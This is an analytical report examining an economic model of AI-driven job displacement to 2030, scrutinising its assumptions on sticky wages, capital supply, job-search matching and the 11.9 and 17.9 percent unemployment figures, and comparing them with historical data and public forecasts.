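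Inflation could also produce much of the fall in real pay in the extreme scenario. With inflation of 2 percent a year, a pay freeze lasting three and a half years would lower cognitive workers' real pay by roughly the 6 percent it falls between mid-2026 and 2030. But if pay stayed on the no-AI path until the last two years, employers would also have to cut dollar pay by about 5 percent. These calculations are rough because the model has no inflation, but they make the baseline wage path look achievable.

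Workers may be more willing to take pay cuts than employers are to offer them. Davis and Krolikowski (2025), in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, surveyed people receiving unemployment insurance. Most would have accepted a pay cut of 5 to 10 percent to save their jobs, and a third would have accepted 25 percent, yet employers and workers had hardly ever discussed a cut. About a quarter of the layoffs failed the theoretical test for an efficient separation, which suggests that a deal on pay could have left both sides better off.

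Davis and Krolikowski ran the survey in Illinois between September 2018 and July 2019, when inflation was low and jobs were plentiful. People facing mass displacement might accept larger pay cuts. Still, only a third of respondents would have accepted a 25 percent cut, and the flexible run requires a far deeper one.

*Why Firms Lay Off Workers instead of Cutting Wages*, by Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues, examines employers' reasons by linking a large survey of Danish firms to administrative records. Most firms could cut pay but often chose not to, because they expected lower morale and more resignations. Layoffs did limited damage to the morale of those who stayed, and firms could choose whom to let go. Of the firms that had laid people off, 73 percent agreed that a pay cut would not have helped. In the 2021 survey, 15 percent of firms with falling revenue cut pay, though layoffs were more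 common.

The Danish answers also raise doubt about the model's assumption that a low enough wage always saves the job. If firms use layoffs to change which workers they employ, cheaper labor would save fewer jobs than the flexible run implies. The evidence makes fully flexible pay implausible and a one-year half-life defensible, but it cannot show whether 0.5 or 0.75 is more accurate. The 17.9 percent rate is therefore not a worst case as far as pay is concerned.

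### Why pay rises by a third in other occupations

Pay is sticky only in cognitive occupations. In other occupations, the wage adjusts at once to match the number of people available. If pay in those other occupations stayed on the no-AI path, employers would want about a third more workers in them by 2030, in line with the larger economy. According to a calculation from the paper's results, these occupations have gained only about 14 percent more workers by then, compared with the 39 percent in their target.

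Pay in these occupations has to rise until demand falls to the number of workers available. Because buyers respond weakly to price here too, wages have to rise 33.6 percent. A builder who cannot find enough electricians, for example, pays more for the ones already in the trade, and customers put off projects that are no longer worth the price. If displaced workers moved into these occupations faster, pay would rise less.

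With fully flexible cognitive pay, the increase is even larger, at 70.1 percent, because almost nobody leaves cognitive work and output is higher. At ξ = 0.9, the increase is 21.1 percent, because more displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere and output is lower. Anthropic added the separate wages for the two groups after the first draft, when several reviewers pointed out that pay in the most exposed occupations might diverge from pay elsewhere.

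The gain to the other occupations almost exactly offsets the loss to cognitive workers. Total labor income in the extreme scenario is only 0.5 percent above the no-AI path, and nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital such as data centers and machines. Labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

### Average pay depends on the supply of capital

The average wage of employed people rises 9.7 percent above the no-AI path in the extreme scenario. That result depends on how easily the economy can add capital. AI needs computing equipment to do the work it takes over, and if that equipment is scarce, its owners can charge more for it. In the model, each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital makes the average wage about two thirds of a percent lower than it would otherwise be with the same productivity gain.

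The elasticity of capital supply measures how many percent the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in that rental price. Korinek and colleagues tried four values:

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Elasticity 1 | 3 (baseline) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, against the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Capital stock, against the no-AI path | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
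| Net return to capital, per year | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| GDP, against the no-AI path | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |

The baseline value is half of a long-run estimate by Ben Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in whose model the economy takes decades to adjust. It is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. The stated justification is that investors around the world finance computing capacity and companies can build it in a year or two. If chips, electricity or construction slowed that expansion, the lower value would be more accurate, and the average worker could earn less than they would without AI, even though the economy would be a fifth larger.

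Workers as a whole can also lose income under milder conditions, if a technology replaces many people but cuts costs only modestly. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI capabilities, adoption and productivity gain with the extreme scenario's automation share, search discount and absence of new tasks, and set the elasticity at 1. In this case, GDP rises 7.2 percent, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP.

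Target employment stays the same at every elasticity because two effects cancel out. Scarce capital reduces output, which lowers demand for workers in the other occupations, but it also reduces the common wage, which raises demand for them by the same amount.

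## Matching displaced workers to job openings

After cognitive employers lay people off, unemployment depends on how long those people take to find other work. In the extreme scenario, most take a very long time. Employers who are laying off cognitive workers do not advertise cognitive jobs, so the only openings are in other occupations, where former cognitive workers are at a heavy disadvantage in the model. In a month with layoffs, a displaced worker has at most a 3 percent chance of finding a job, compared with about 21.5 percent for an unemployed cognitive worker in normal times. Both figures follow from the paper's equations and parameters, though the paper does not state them.

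Two of the scenario's assumptions control the pace of matching. The search discount, μ, measures how effective a person's job search is outside their old group of occupations compared with within it. A value of 1 means no disadvantage, and lower values mean a larger one. The posting speed, θ_H, is the fraction of their worker shortfall that expanding occupations advertise as openings each month.

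### One month in the model

Each month starts with employers deciding how many positions to advertise. In the expanding occupations, they replace the people who quit and try to close part of the gap to their target employment:

openings = (quit rate + θ_H × shortfall) × employment ÷ normal filling rate

The shortfall is the log difference between current employment and next month's target. The normal filling rate is the share of openings that employers expect to fill within a month. It is 64 percent in these occupations, so employers advertise 100 positions to hire 64 people.

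Cognitive employers advertise only to replace people who quit, and in a month with layoffs they replace nobody.

Unemployed people then look for work in both groups of occupations. The model adds up their "effective search", in which people from outside the group count for less:

effective job seekers in other occupations = unemployed people from those occupations + μ × unemployed people from cognitive occupations

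Swapping the groups in the same formula gives the effective number of job seekers in cognitive occupations. If μ is 0.04, a hundred unemployed accountants count as only four people looking for work in construction, transport, food service and other non-cognitive occupations. An accountant always searches with full effectiveness for cognitive jobs and with effectiveness μ for others, and cannot redirect effort when cognitive openings disappear.

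A matching function turns job seekers (S) and openings (v) into hires:

hires = χ × S × v ÷ (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

Korinek and colleagues set ι, which governs the curve's shape, to 1.27 and χ, the efficiency of matching, to 0.76. They took the function's form from *Job Destruction and Propagation of Shocks* (Ramey, den Haan and Watson, 2000), a study of how swings in job losses magnify and prolong recessions. Putting different numbers of openings into the formula gives the following numbers of hires.

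| Openings per 100 effective job seekers | Hires in the month | Share of openings filled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 73% |
| 33 (about normal) | 21 | 64% |
| 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 300 | 64 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 73 | 7% |

In the model, extra openings help a great deal when jobs are scarce and very little when they are plentiful. However many positions employers advertise, they never hire more than 76 of every 100 effective job seekers in a month. That ceiling depends on χ, which is set so that employers fill 65 percent of openings within a month in normal times, the rate estimated from the government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey for 2010–19.

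Each person's chance of finding a job combines the two markets. For someone from a cognitive occupation:

job-finding rate = hires per effective job seeker in cognitive occupations + μ × hires per effective job seeker in other occupations

At the end of each month, the model adds people who quit or lost their jobs to the unemployed and removes those who found jobs. A former accountant who becomes a driver counts as a member of the other group from then on. The model has no direct moves from one job to another, so everyone who changes group is unemployed in between.

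In a normal month, cognitive occupations hire 17.9 of every 100 effective job seekers, and other occupations hire 21.3. An unemployed cognitive worker therefore has a chance of 17.9 + 0.17 × 21.3 = 21.5 percent. More than four fifths of that chance comes from openings in the worker's own group. (These figures come from solving the model's equations for normal times, which the paper does not do for each group separately.)

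### The normal search discount

The value of 0.17 comes from Current Population Survey data on unemployed people between 2010 and 2019. Of those from cognitive occupations who found a job, 19 percent took one outside cognitive work. Of those from other occupations who found a job, 11 percent took a cognitive one. Overall, 14.3 percent of people who found a job moved between the two groups.

Raw survey data would exaggerate these moves. When survey staff code a person's old and new jobs independently, they sometimes give the same occupation two different codes, and the person appears to have changed career. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023), in *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation Over the Business Cycle*, estimated how often this happens by using a mid-1980s change in how another large household survey conducted interviews. About 20 percent of people who had returned to the same occupation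 appeared to have changed it. They then used the probability of each coding mistake to estimate the moves people had really made. Korinek and colleagues applied this correction to the data in the study's replication files.

The share of people who change group is not itself the search discount, because it also depends on where the jobs are. If other occupations hire faster, more cognitive workers will end up in them, whatever their disadvantage. The authors remove this effect by using the odds of changing group in both directions. Let r be hires per effective job seeker in other occupations divided by the same number in cognitive occupations. Then:

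- For cognitive workers, the odds of changing group are 19 ÷ 81 = 0.23, which equals μ × r.
- For other workers, the odds are 11 ÷ 89 = 0.12, which equals μ ÷ r.

Multiplying the two odds cancels r and leaves μ² = 0.23 × 0.12, so μ is 0.17.

This method assumes that the disadvantage is the same in both directions and that the difference between 19 and 11 percent comes only from different hiring rates. In a normal month, the model reproduces the overall share of one in seven, but its two separate shares are about 17 and 13 percent, because equal numbers of people have to move each way in a stable economy.

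People often change occupation after unemployment. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers divided jobs into 21 broad occupations and found that 44.5 percent of people who had been unemployed for at least a month returned to work in a different one. The much lower figure of 14.3 percent for moves across the model's dividing line means that most career changes stay on one side of it, as when an office clerk goes into sales. The value of 0.17 is well founded as an average for ordinary times. It combines everything that keeps job seekers from crossing the line, including missing skills, their own reluctance and employers' preferences.

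### Why the scenarios use 0.08 and 0.04

The discount is 0.17, its normal value, in the modest scenario, 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say that nobody can estimate the right value precisely, because AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers, but they give two reasons to expect that matching displaced workers to openings will be harder than in the past.

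The average hides large differences among cognitive workers. When unemployed sales and office workers find a job, it is outside cognitive occupations 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. A search discount fitted only to managers and professionals would be about 0.09.

This difference is real, but it justifies using 0.09 for the whole group only if AI displaces mainly managers and professionals. The average of 0.17 already includes them, and the same method gives a discount of roughly 0.3 for sales and office workers. Anthropic names coders and call center agents, who are office workers, as people who may have to switch.

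Displaced workers could still come from a different mix of occupations than people who lose their jobs today. Since 19 percent is halfway between 10 and 28, about half of the cognitive job-finders in the data must have come from sales and office jobs, although these jobs make up only 30 percent of cognitive employment. If layoffs affected all cognitive workers equally, managers and professionals would make up a larger share of the unemployed than they do now. That would lower the discount to between 0.13 and 0.15, by a rough calculation from the published shares.

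The paper's other reason for lowering the search discount is crowding. It says that "crossing is presumably even harder" when a large part of a group searches at once for jobs that other occupations have not yet created. But lowering the discount for these reasons counts them twice, because the model already accounts for both elsewhere. The matching function lowers everyone's chances when there are many job seekers per opening, and the posting speed determines how quickly employers advertise the new jobs.

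A better argument for a low value, which the paper does not make, is that the people who change group in normal times are probably those who find it easiest. They may have done similar work before or already wanted to leave office work. Mass layoffs would also affect people without these advantages, whose chances could be well below the average of those who moved in the past.

Past downturns offer some support for a lower discount. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers found that unemployed people change occupation less often in recessions. Job searches lengthen for everyone, but by about 35 percent more for people who change occupation than for those who return to their old one. The study's explanation is that many people wait for their old line of work to recover.

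That explanation also gives a reason to doubt a discount as low as 0.04. Waiting makes sense in a recession, when the old jobs may come back. In the extreme scenario they don't, and people who realized this would presumably look elsewhere sooner. Unemployed people also become somewhat more willing or able to switch occupations over time. Among those out of work for at least nine months, 54.6 percent changed occupation. But the model's search discount stays the same from 2024 to 2030, and someone who has been looking for a job for two years has the same chance of finding one as someone who lost a job last month.

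On this evidence, a discount below 0.17 is reasonable for a period of mass layoffs, and 0.08 is pessimistic but defensible. No direct evidence supports 0.04, which is less than a quarter of the survey figure and less than half of the figure for managers and professionals.

### Faster hiring in the more disruptive scenarios

Employers in the expanding occupations advertise 10 percent of their shortfall each month in the modest scenario, 25 percent in the substantial scenario and 50 percent in the extreme scenario. Faster posting by itself reduces unemployment, so it offsets part of the effect of the lower search discount.

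Korinek and colleagues describe the three values as assumptions and cite no data for them. The posting speed represents how many people the growing occupations can recruit and train. Builders and transport companies would plausibly advertise faster in a booming economy where they lack a fifth of the workers they want. It is less obvious that they could train newcomers five times as fast as in the modest scenario.

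Employers who advertise half the shortfall may fill less than half of it, because they decide how many positions to advertise as if they could still fill 64 percent of them in a month. If applicants are scarce, they fill far fewer, and in the model they cannot advertise more to make up for it.

### A displaced worker's chances in the extreme scenario

In a month with layoffs, there are no cognitive openings, so the first part of a cognitive worker's job-finding rate is zero. The second part is μ times the number of hires per effective job seeker in other occupations, and that number can never exceed 0.76. In the extreme scenario, μ is 0.04, so the worker's chance of finding a job in such a month is at most 0.04 × 0.76, or about 3 percent.

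If that chance stayed the same, the average search would last at least 33 months. Only about 31 percent of displaced workers would find a job within a year, compared with about 95 percent of unemployed cognitive workers in normal times. Most of the displacement happens in 2028 and 2029, so most displaced workers are still looking for work when the scenario ends.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other two discounts. It shows how long people would search if cognitive openings disappeared, which happens only in the extreme scenario. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's parameters.

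| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search discount, μ | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed per month, θ_H | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Highest monthly chance of a job without cognitive openings | 12.9% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Shortest average search without cognitive openings | 8 months | 16 months | 33 months |

The paper's results for the start of 2030 are enough to reconstruct roughly what happens in that month. The reconstruction below assumes that layoffs are still going on, and it gives people and openings as percentages of the labor force.

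| | Normal month | Extreme scenario, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people from cognitive occupations | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| Unemployed people from other occupations | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Openings in cognitive occupations | 0.6 | 0 |
| Openings in other occupations | 0.8 | about 8 |
| Effective job seekers in other occupations | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hires into other occupations | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Share of those openings filled within the month | 64% | 17% |
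| Monthly chance of a job for a cognitive worker | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| Monthly chance of a job for another worker | 24% | 67% |

The extreme scenario combines mass unemployment with a severe labor shortage. Nearly six times as many cognitive workers are unemployed as in normal times, but each displaced worker counts as only a twenty-fifth of an applicant, so employers in other occupations have fewer effective applicants than usual. Those employers advertise ten times as many positions as usual and fill only about a sixth of them. Displaced workers stay unemployed because they count for so little as applicants, not because too many people are competing for jobs, since there are about four openings for every effective job seeker.

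The two assumptions affect this month very differently. The following figures are calculated by changing one assumption at a time while keeping the numbers of employed and unemployed people fixed.

| Change to the extreme scenario | Monthly chance of a job for a displaced worker |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.7% |
| Posting speed of 25% instead of 50% | 2.4% |
| Posting speed of 10% instead of 50% | 2.1% |
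| Search discount of 0.08 instead of 0.04 | 5.2% |
| Search discount of 0.17 instead of 0.04 | 10.4% |

Posting openings faster offsets little of the effect of the low search discount, because openings are already plentiful. Doubling the discount nearly doubles a displaced worker's chances of finding a job. If the discount were at its normal value of 0.17, the average search would last about 10 months at this month's hiring rates. That is more than twice as long as usual but far less than three years.

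These one-month figures are not enough to work out what unemployment would be in 2030 with a different search discount. If displaced workers found jobs faster in 2028, employers in other occupations would have smaller shortfalls in 2029 and would advertise fewer jobs. Cognitive pay would also follow a different path. Only a full run of the model can combine these effects. The paper includes no run that changes only the search discount, so readers cannot tell how much of the 11.9 percent unemployment rate depends on setting it to 0.04.

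The run with fully flexible pay also uses a discount of 0.04 but does not produce mass unemployment, so a low discount alone is not enough to cause it. The discount becomes important once employers have laid people off.

### Whether the matching function matters

Many economists use a different matching function, the Cobb–Douglas form, in which hires equal a constant × S^α × v^(1−α). With this form, a 1 percent increase in job seekers always raises hires by α percent. Korinek and colleagues rejected it because it can produce more hires than there are job seekers or openings. Modelers have to prevent this by capping hires, which would put kinks in the scenarios' paths.

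The choice of matching function can affect results. *Nonlinear Search and Matching Explained* (Bernstein, Richter and Throckmorton, 2021) compared the function used in the scenarios with the Cobb–Douglas form in a standard model of the US labor market. With the scenarios' function, the job-finding rate falls more sharply after bad news when it is already low, so the model produces deep recessions more readily. The Cobb–Douglas form matched the US data better. In particular, the scenarios' function predicted more extreme swings in unemployment than the country has experienced.

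This criticism matters little for displaced workers in the extreme scenario. Both functions give zero hires in cognitive occupations when there are no openings. In other occupations, a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights on job seekers and openings, set to match the normal month, would raise a displaced worker's monthly chance of being hired at the start of 2030 from 2.7 to about 2.9 percent. Even if employers hired every effective job seeker at once, the chance would be only 4 percent, or an average search of 25 months. The search discount keeps the chance low under either function. These figures are calculations from the paper's parameters.

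### How long the public expects a search to take

A Morning Consult survey asked 10,980 US adults how long it would take someone who lost a job to AI and needed to switch occupations to find work. Respondents were first told that someone who loses a job in normal times typically takes about three months to find another. Each respondent was randomly asked about either 2027 or 2030, and the authors used only the 2030 answers. The median answer was about eight months, and the middle half of answers ranged from about five to 20 months.

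Korinek and colleagues converted each answer into a search discount:

μ = 0.17 × 3 ÷ months

Three months gives the normal value of 0.17, and eight months gives 0.064, which is between the values in the substantial and extreme scenarios. The answer "more than 3 years, or would never find a new job" was interpreted as a discount of zero, so the displaced person can never change groups.

Under this formula, the extreme scenario's discount of 0.04 corresponds to a search of about 13 months. Under the model's own equations, the average search is at least 33 months in months with layoffs. Whatever search length a respondent names, the model's average in those months is at least 2.6 times as long.

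The two numbers differ because the formula starts from the wrong group of people. Three months is meant to describe a typical job seeker, and most cognitive job seekers find work in their own group of occupations. The survey question is about someone who has to leave their occupation. In the model, a cognitive worker who could take only jobs in the other group would need about 28 months to find one even in normal times, with the discount at 0.17. The formula treats that person as someone who needs three. (The model's average search for all workers in normal times is also somewhat longer than three months, at a little over four.)

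Without cognitive openings, the average search in the extreme scenario lasts nearly three times as long as the 13 months used to express its discount. A reader who sees only the 13-month figure may think that displaced workers need about a year to find work again, which sounds bad but believable. For the average search to last 13 months without cognitive openings, the discount would have to be at least 0.10, two and a half times the scenario's value. Anthropic's online explorer uses the same formula to convert visitors' answers into search discounts, so visitors who expect a search of about a year can get much longer unemployment than they had in mind.

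The public's answers still imply only mild unemployment. The median rate the model produces from them is 4.6 percent, both for all workers and for cognitive workers. This matches the overall rate in the substantial scenario, even though the median respondent expected a slower job search than that scenario assumes. Respondents also expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it can do, and about half of that use to be alongside a worker. Few people then have to change occupation, so the difficulty of changing affects few people.

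The faulty conversion probably has little effect on the 4.6 percent figure, because cognitive employers keep advertising jobs in mild scenarios. It is more likely to affect the results for respondents who expect rapid automation. When their answers lead to layoffs, the model makes displaced workers search for longer than the respondents said, so it overstates the unemployment their views imply.

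## Reading the 11.9 and 17.9 percent figures

At the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario, about 47 percent of the labor force works in cognitive occupations and 41 percent in other occupations. Another 10 percent is unemployed after a cognitive job, and a little under 2 percent is unemployed after a job elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues publish the two unemployment rates but not these head counts. The counts follow from published figures in four steps:

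- **Cognitive jobs.** Anthropic puts 62.2 percent of workers in cognitive occupations in 2026, which is 59.8 percent of the labor force. A fall of 21.5 percent leaves 47.0 percent.
- **Unemployed cognitive workers.** If 17.9 percent of the group is unemployed, the 47.0 percent with jobs make up the other 82.1 percent of it. The whole group is therefore 57.2 percent of the labor force, and its unemployed members are 10.2 percent.
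- **Other unemployed workers.** Total unemployment is 11.9 percent, so 1.7 percent remains.
- **Other jobs.** Everyone else, 41.1 percent of the labor force, works in the other occupations.

| Share of the labor force | Normal times | Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Number of people, with the 2025 labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in cognitive occupations | 60.0% | 47.0% | 80 million |
| Working in other occupations | 36.2% | 41.1% | 70 million |
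| Unemployed, last job cognitive | 1.8% | 10.2% | 17 million |
| Unemployed, last job elsewhere | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3 million |

By 2030, 14 percent of the labor force would have to move from cognitive to other occupations for both groups to reach their target employment. Cognitive employers have already cut jobs equal to 13 of those 14 points, but the other occupations have added only about 5. The difference of 8 points is the rise in unemployment, from 3.8 to 11.9 percent.

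In the substantial scenario, according to Anthropic, AI displaces 2.5 percent of workers between 2026 and 2030. By the end of that period, 1.8 percent of workers have changed groups and 0.7 percent still need to. More than two thirds of displaced workers have therefore moved, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario. The extreme scenario displaces about five times as many people and leaves more than ten times as many still waiting to move.

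Unemployment among workers from the other occupations falls in the extreme scenario, from 5.4 to about 4 percent, because employers are so short of staff that they quickly rehire anyone with experience in the field. Cognitive workers normally have about half the unemployment rate of everyone else, but by 2030 their rate is more than four times that of other workers. The national figure of 11.9 percent averages these two very different labor markets, so it doesn't describe either one well.

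### What the 17.9 percent rate counts

Korinek and colleagues describe 17.9 percent as the rate for workers who "began in cognitive occupations". In the model's equations, however, people belong to the group they last worked in, so an accountant who becomes a truck driver no longer counts toward the cognitive rate. Official unemployment rates by occupation are also based on a person's last job, so the government's survey could produce a comparable figure.

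Cognitive workers who move to other kinds of work have found jobs, so leaving them out makes the unemployment rate higher than it would be for the original group. The effect is small because few have moved. Cognitive workers, employed and unemployed, fall from 61.8 to 57.2 percent of the labor force. By a rough calculation from the head counts, the unemployment rate for everyone originally in the group would be about 17 percent.

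People who give up looking for work could make a bigger difference. The model assumes nobody gives up, and the official unemployment rate doesn't count people who do. If a quarter of the unemployed cognitive workers stopped looking, the official rate would be 9.6 percent overall and 14 percent for cognitive workers, with the same number of jobs lost. Long searches make giving up quite likely, so anyone checking the scenario against real data would also need to look at how many people are employed.

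### Two figures reported as "one in five"

Two results of the extreme scenario are easy to confuse because both round to one in five. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) describes an economy in which nearly a fifth of office workers are out of a job, which refers to the 17.9 percent unemployment rate. Jassem's *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?* (2026) describes the possible loss of one in five white-collar jobs, which refers to the 21.5 percent fall in cognitive employment since mid-2026.

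The unemployment rate is a share of the people attached to cognitive occupations in 2030, while the fall in employment is a share of the jobs in 2026. About two thirds of the lost jobs correspond to additional unemployed cognitive workers, and the rest to people who have joined the other group.

The two figures are close only because so few displaced workers have found other work. The paper's target employment implies that if everyone could change occupation immediately, cognitive employment would be about 23 percent lower than in mid-2026, but unemployment would stay at its normal level. A large fall in cognitive employment is therefore not by itself evidence of mass unemployment. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent, while cognitive workers' unemployment rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points.

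### A single month on a rising path

Both unemployment rates, like the paper's other 2030 results, are for January 2030, so "by 2030" means three and a half years after the scenarios begin in mid-2026.

Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. The table shows this through the share of the labor force that would have had to move between 2024 and each date, calculated for this report from the paper's adoption curves and formula for target employment.

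| Start of | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 2029 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| 2030 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 14.1% |

By the start of 2028, the extreme scenario has required slightly less movement than the substantial scenario requires by 2030. More than half of the extreme scenario's total comes in 2029 alone, so the country could still appear to be heading for a fairly mild outcome two years before unemployment reaches 11.9 percent.

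Unemployment is still rising when the scenario ends. In January 2030, cognitive employers are cutting jobs equal to roughly half a percent of the labor force each month, and other occupations are adding about half as many workers. If the adoption curves continued for one more year, the share of the labor force that had to move would grow from 14 to about 24 percent. The scenario does not go beyond 2030, largely because the model leaves out advances in robotics, so this extension only shows how steep the curves are at the end.

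The 11.9 percent rate is also temporary. If AI stopped spreading in January 2030, other occupations would keep hiring, cognitive pay would keep adjusting, and unemployment would gradually fall back to around 4 percent. The model assumes that there will eventually be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, which rules out a permanent loss of work. The scenario is therefore about how painful and slow the transition could be, and it provides no evidence on whether AI could leave people permanently without work.

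### Comparison with past unemployment

Korinek and colleagues compare 11.9 percent, a rate for one month, with past peaks that are annual averages, which smooth out the worst months. The comparison changes when both rates are monthly or both are annual. The historical rates below are official figures, except the 1933 rate, which is a later estimate.

| | Worst month | Worst annual average |
|---|---|---|
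| Great Depression | no monthly survey | about 25% (1933) |
| Early 1980s | 10.8% (late 1982) | 9.7% (1982) |
| After the financial crisis | 10.0% (October 2009) | 9.6% (2010) |
| Covid-19 recession | 14.8% (April 2020) | 8.1% (2020) |
| Extreme scenario | 11.9% (January 2030) | about 10% (2029) |

Solving the model's equations approximately gives an unemployment rate of between 8 and 9 percent at the start of 2029 in the scenario, which implies an estimated average of about 10 percent for the year. That average would be about as high as in the worst years since the Second World War. The average for 2030 would be higher if unemployment kept rising.

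As a monthly rate, 11.9 percent would be higher than the rate in any month since records began in 1948, except April and May 2020. Including the 2025 number of unemployed people who had never worked would raise it to about 12.3 percent without changing its ranking.

April 2020 is a poor guide to the extreme scenario. More than three quarters of the unemployed that month were on temporary layoff, and the unemployment rate was below 7 percent by the end of the year because many of them went back to their old jobs, which no longer exist in the scenario. The years after 2008 are closer in this respect, since unemployment fell slowly, but employers throughout the economy had few openings then. In the scenario, employers in other occupations have far more openings than they can fill, while employers of cognitive workers are still cutting jobs.

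Unemployment was much worse in the 1930s. The 1933 rate was about twice the January 2030 rate, and the annual average stayed above 14 percent from 1931 to 1940. Those estimates count people in government work-relief programs as unemployed, whereas today's survey would count them as employed. Using today's definition would narrow the gap but not close it.

Korinek and colleagues call the 17.9 percent rate for cognitive workers "far above any postwar rate in the United States", but that compares one group of workers with the whole country. Smaller groups have had similar rates. For example, around 20 percent of construction workers were unemployed in 2010. A rate this high would be new for a group that makes up more than half of the labor force and normally has little unemployment.

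An earlier Anthropic study offers a benchmark for office workers. In it, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory considered what a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" would look like, Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*. National unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent in the financial crisis. A similar doubling in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI would raise their rate from 3 to 6 percent, which the researchers said their method would clearly detect. The extreme scenario's rate is about three times that 6 percent, in a much larger group. The substantial scenario's 4.5 percent is below it, although an average across all cognitive workers could hide a higher rate in the most exposed jobs.

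### Other statements about AI and unemployment

In the best-known warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The extreme scenario falls within that period, mid-2026 to mid-2030, and its overall unemployment rate is near the bottom of Amodei's range. With very rigid pay, the rate rises to 15.2 percent, but none of the runs in the paper's tables reaches 20 percent. The model cannot test the claim about entry-level jobs because it does not distinguish junior from senior workers.

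Amodei also described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job. The extreme scenario has faster growth and lower unemployment. The two unemployment figures are not strictly comparable, because Amodei did not say which people he was counting, and many people without jobs are retired, studying or caring for relatives. Anthropic's planning covers a similar range. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes a "10% scenario", and Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* discusses the company's plans for a higher figure.

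Amodei's position has shifted since then. According to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amodei suggested in May 2026 that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, people can expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive. A month later, Amodei said that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The extreme scenario does not support the claim that job loss will last, because unemployment in the model eventually returns to near its normal level.

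In July 2026, McCrory, one of the scenarios' authors, did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". This forecast is largely compatible with the extreme scenario, in which the share of the labor force that has to move grows by only about one percentage point between mid-2026 and mid-2027, by the same calculation as in the table of dates. Low unemployment in the summer of 2027 would therefore do little to rule out that scenario.

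Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects much faster change than the extreme scenario. Angelo reported in March 2026 that Suleyman estimated AI would replace most professional work within 12 to 18 months. In the extreme scenario, AI does only about 12 percent of cognitive work at the start of 2028 and 48 percent two years later. Suleyman's estimate does not include an unemployment rate. Job losses would also depend on pay, new tasks and hiring elsewhere.

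Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described three scenarios in a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), but gave no unemployment rate or date for any of them. In the first, gradual adoption, unemployment may rise somewhat for a time, but most workers keep their jobs or find new ones. The second is a "jobless boom", with rapid growth, soaring layoffs and widespread unemployment. In the third, AI progress stalls and the main danger shifts to the financial system, because investors have paid for capacity that nobody needs. Barr judged that the research so far fitted gradual adoption best but did not rule out the more extreme outcomes.

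Like the extreme scenario, the jobless boom combines rapid growth with mass layoffs, but it is harsher in two ways. Robots and self-driving vehicles also take over many manufacturing and transport jobs, which are among the jobs that displaced office workers move into in Korinek and colleagues' model. And over time, a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable" and people leave the labor force. Because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, it could eventually fall in Barr's scenario even if few of them found another job.

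## Testing the move to electrician and nurse

According to Anthropic's online explorer, displaced coders and call center agents may have to move into jobs that AI affects less, such as electrician or nurse. The model behind the explorer has only two groups of workers, with one wage each, and doesn't represent electricians or nurses separately, so its results don't depend on these examples. But in the extreme scenario, millions of people would have to make moves like these, so it matters whether they could.

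### Registered nurses count as cognitive workers

The first two digits of an occupation's official code determine its group in the model.

| Occupation | Official code | Occupational family | Group in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 15-1252 | Computer and mathematical | Cognitive |
| Customer service representatives | 43-4051 | Office and administrative support | Cognitive |
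| Electricians | 47-2111 | Construction and extraction | Other |
| Registered nurses | 29-1141 | Healthcare practitioners and technical | Cognitive |
| Licensed practical nurses | 29-2061 | Healthcare practitioners and technical | Cognitive |
| Nursing assistants | 31-1131 | Healthcare support | Other |

A coder who becomes an electrician leaves the cognitive group, but one who becomes a registered nurse stays in it, so the model doesn't count the new nurse among the 14 percent of the labor force who have to move. The nurse example would work if it meant nursing assistants, who help patients wash, eat and move around, but Americans don't usually call them nurses.

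The technical paper contains the same slip. Korinek and colleagues justify the search discount for people who change groups by noting that a software engineer does not become "an electrician or a nurse at once", but the discount applies only to the move to electrician.

Elsewhere in the explorer, a nurse is the main example of someone whose own job AI changes. AI might chart patients' vital signs and order supplies for the ward, but it can't bathe a patient. That example fits the classification but is hard to reconcile with the idea of nursing as a refuge from AI.

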